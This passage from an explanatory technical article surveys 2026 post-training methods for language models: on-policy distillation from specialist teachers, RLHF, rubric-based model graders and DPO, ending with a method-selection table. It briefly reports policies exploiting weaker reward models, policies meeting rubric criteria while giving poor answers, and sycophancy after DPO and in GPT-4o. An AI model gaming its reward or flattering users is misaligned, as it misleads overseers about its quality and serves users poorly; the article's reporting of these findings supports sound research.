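If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30 and training makes it less likely. The teacher scores each token in one pass over the student's answer, without generating any text. GRPO, by contrast, gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage.

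These advantages, summed over the tokens of an answer and averaged over the student's answers, equal −KL(π ‖ π_teacher), which is RLHF's KL penalty with the teacher in place of the reference model. DPO's derivation showed that maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the best policy. Distilling a teacher that had reached π* would therefore solve the RLHF problem without a reward model at this stage. Real teachers only approximate π*, and the student also copies their errors.

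DeepSeek adopted on-policy distillation for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. It trained each specialist model with SFT and then GRPO, and distilled more than ten of these specialists into the final model. This replaced the stage in which the previous model had trained on all kinds of reward together. DeepSeek says the change avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixing rewards or merging weights directly.

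DeepSeek also changed the calculation, because scoring only the sampled token is noisy. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the student and 0.8 and 0.2 under the teacher. The advantage is −0.12 if the student samples the common token and 0.69 if it samples the rare one, although the average is only −0.04. DeepSeek computes the average over all roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary at every position, and reports steadier training. Storing all those probabilities for ten huge teachers would take too much memory, so it stores each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when needed.

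In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA gives another reason for training separate specialists. As the number of training environments grows, each contributes fewer examples to a batch, so the model learns less about each one. NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers and ran the cycle twice, starting some of the second round's teachers from the first round's student.

Distillation worked well on many tasks but not all:

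| Model and benchmark | Student before | Student after | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 54.1 | 50.0 (the student itself) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 86.2 | 90.1 (the student itself) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, IFBench (checkable instructions) | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
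| Nemotron 3 Ultra, Multi-Challenge (multi-turn conversation) | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, HLE (very hard exam questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Xiaomi presents the method as a way to avoid trade-offs between skills, but the drop in creative writing performance shows that some remain. No specialist was better than the student at creative writing, so the student had little to gain in that skill and could still get worse at it while learning others.

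The gain on HLE was small for a different reason. NVIDIA's reasoning teacher had been trained on a large set of solutions that were not in the student's training data. On-policy distillation scores only the student's own outputs, so the student learns little about approaches it almost never uses. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples has the same limit.

A brief SFT stage on the teacher's data can reduce this mismatch. On GDPval, a set of office tasks, the student scored 28.9 at the start, 35.3 after distillation alone, and 46.7 after SFT and distillation. But on HLE, the extra SFT made almost no difference.

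Other developers have adopted the recipe. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 in the same family, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an engineering model with four teachers. That model's loss is the forward KL divergence, KL(π_teacher ‖ π), which averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. To save computation, the loss treats only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens individually and groups the rest together.

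### Where preference tuning fits in

In its version, NVIDIA mostly uses preference tuning to train one of the teachers. The chat teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra went through several rounds of RLHF. After each round, the developers tested it on their own chat benchmarks to find weaknesses, then collected data to address them.

They also found that larger policies were better at exploiting the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy. NVIDIA built its new reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, and trained it on more data.

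NVIDIA also used RLHF in training its teacher model for instruction following and factual accuracy, to keep answers helpful and to prevent overfitting to the checkable tasks. Pyatkin and colleagues had seen such overfitting when they trained models on checkable instructions.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) shows how much of a model's distillation can draw on preference tuning. The alignment teacher, which NVIDIA trained mainly with RLHF, supplied the scores for 20% of the prompts in the first distillation stage and 30% in the second. By the stated batch sizes, that is about 15,000 of 56,000 prompts, with one answer each. Distillation was a small part of the total work, since the student's earlier reinforcement learning had used nearly a million answers and the teachers also had to be trained.

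NVIDIA extended the second stage to more prompts because chat quality improved more slowly than performance on reasoning and agent tasks. It also reduced the teacher's influence by scoring tokens against a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. A token's advantage then can't fall below about −0.22, so a few tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability can't dominate an update.

The smaller model, Lightning, had no distillation stage, only SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A likely reason is the cost of training several teachers for a 30-billion-parameter model.

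### Rubrics and model graders

RLHF's original reward model outputs one number with no explanation. Developers increasingly use a language model that writes out its reasoning before grading an answer, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. For the question about the blue sky, the criteria might be that the answer names scattering, says that blue light scatters more than red, keeps to one sentence and avoids filler. If the vague answer A meets one criterion, B two and C all four, their rewards are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. GRPO can use these numbers just as it uses a reward model's scores.

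Xiaomi used this method to train for helpfulness and safety, with a strong model as the judge and a reference answer alongside each rubric. DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that a program can't check. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy grades the answers itself, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. DeepSeek reports that a small but varied set of human annotations was enough, because the model could apply its own reasoning to new cases.

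A grader of this kind gets more capable as the policy does, which should help with the problem NVIDIA found in small reward models. It may also share the policy's blind spots. In Guo and colleagues' tests of online DPO, a judge of the policy's own size helped much less than a larger one. That result may not apply to DeepSeek's grader, which, unlike theirs, receives its own training.

NVIDIA's grader scores two answers and ranks them. Developers can change what they reward by giving it new written principles, without collecting new labels or training a new reward model. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the grader assessed the answers against each principle and then gave an overall score, and RLHF used only the overall score. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA switched to the average of the individual rubric scores. It also compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B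 instead of with the policy's other answers.

A fixed opponent keeps rewards comparable throughout training, but the policy may learn less once it wins easily. Munos and colleagues got poor results when they trained only against a fixed SFT model. NVIDIA's opponent, however, was a strong outside model, and rubric scores can still distinguish between two answers that both beat it.

Graders increase the compute needed for reinforcement learning because they generate text too. NVIDIA says that penalising its new grader for long reasoning made training much faster. Human preferences are still needed, since the alignment teacher's training data included newly collected ones.

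Rubrics turn a vague preference into something closer to a checklist, so a policy can meet the criteria and still give a poor answer. Doing well with graders and following checkable instructions also still appear to be separate skills. Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 52.7 on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, well above Nemotron 3 Ultra's 34.3, but only 70.9 on IFBench, where the older and larger Ultra scored 82.9. The two models differ in many ways, so the change in rewards may not explain these results.

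### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made public

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full recipes for their leading models, with the losses, data and settings that Xiaomi and NVIDIA give. OpenAI described InstructGPT in detail in 2022. When it explained the GPT-4o sycophancy problem, it confirmed that it still used reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals in 2025, but it did not name the algorithm. Anthropic published Constitutional AI in 2022, and Google's researchers have published several preference-tuning methods with tests on PaLM 2. The methods a company's researchers publish may differ from those used in its products.

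Lambert names the latest GPT models as users of on-policy distillation from several teachers, but his slides cite no OpenAI document for this. He also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their computing power. In that estimate, the share for pretraining falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for reinforcement learning and other post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for later quarters are projections, and they don't separate preference tuning from mathematics, coding or agent training. Both companies therefore probably have the equipment to use online methods for preferences, but the estimate doesn't show whether they do.

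### Can DPO produce the best models?

Lambert, who helped to develop Zephyr, Tülu and Olmo, calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He offers this as a hypothesis about why the method seldom comes up at the leading companies. He thinks DPO works well in recipes that mix training data from many other models, as Olmo's does, and may add less in cleaner ones. Most large developers have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance.

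Several results support him. Offline DPO performed much worse than online DPO in Meta's experiments, and slightly worse than PPO in Ivison and colleagues' tests. The specialist recipes of 2026 also support his view, since Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all describe using reinforcement learning to train their teacher models.

But the developers' choices are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that already runs reinforcement learning for coding and mathematics has a reason to use it for preferences too, even if DPO would do equally well. Meta was the last developer to publish a comparison of tuned DPO with reinforcement learning on the same model at the largest scale. That comparison, for Llama 3, favoured DPO.

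The strongest objection to Lambert's judgement is that it applies only to DPO on fixed data. Online DPO roughly matched GRPO in Meta's experiments and was among the best methods on both tasks with a reward model in Spangher and colleagues' seventeen-way comparison. If DPO's loss is not the weak point, developers could reach higher peak performance by generating new pairs during training, but they would lose much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

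Small teams may not need the highest possible performance. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) adapted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to statistics and compared DPO with GRPO. They found that DPO was more consistent and gave better results, using preference pairs generated by Gemini, a stronger model. They also found that versions that started from the pretrained Llama, rather than the instruction-tuned one, never learned to reason well about statistics. One small model in one subject can't settle which method is better in general, but many projects are more like this one than like DeepSeek-V4.

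### A guide to choosing

Lambert advises most practitioners to start with a direct method on synthetic preference pairs. The table gives a starting point for some common situations, along with the recipe or experiment each one is based on.

| Situation | Where to start | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existing preference pairs and a few graphics processors | DPO, with a search over β and the learning rate | Zephyr trained in two to four hours on 16 processors, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found little difference between tuned pairwise losses |
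| No pairs, but access to a strong and a weak model | DPO on the strong model's answers against the weak one's, followed by a test for sycophancy | *Olmo 3* used such pairs, and sycophantic agreement more than doubled after its DPO stage |
| Only thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | KTO, with separate tests for flattery | KTO beat DPO in its developers' test with one answer per prompt, but a similar signal may have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy |
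| A small model that needs frequent retraining | Length-normalised DPO on the model's own answers, with a jury of models to score them | Liquid AI chose this for LFM2 to speed up iteration |
| A small team with a specialist subject | An instruction-tuned model, then DPO on pairs from a stronger model | Zeng and Huang got better results from DPO than from GRPO |
| A reliable judge or reward model, and enough compute to generate answers | Semi-online DPO first, then online DPO or GRPO if the gain justifies it | In Meta's tests, new answers every 5 or 10 updates gave most of the benefit of online training |
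| A program that can check answers | GRPO or PPO with verifiable rewards, mixed with preference rewards if the model must also chat | Tülu 3 ran DPO first, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* added RLHF to prevent overfitting |
| Open-ended tasks with clear written criteria | Reinforcement learning with a rubric and a grader at least as capable as the policy | Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all use model graders, and NVIDIA found that policies exploited weaker ones |
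| Many skills that interfere with each other, and a large cluster | Separate specialists, merged by on-policy distillation | MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its best teacher on most benchmarks, but got worse at creative writing |

A project can fit several rows, and the order of the methods then matters. Tülu 3's developers had both preference pairs and checkable tasks, so they ran the offline stage, which needs less compute, first and generated responses during training only for tasks where a program could supply the reward. A team that plans to merge specialist models should start them all from the same SFT model. NVIDIA developed its teachers and student in parallel with different SFT data, and had to add an extra SFT stage before distillation worked well.
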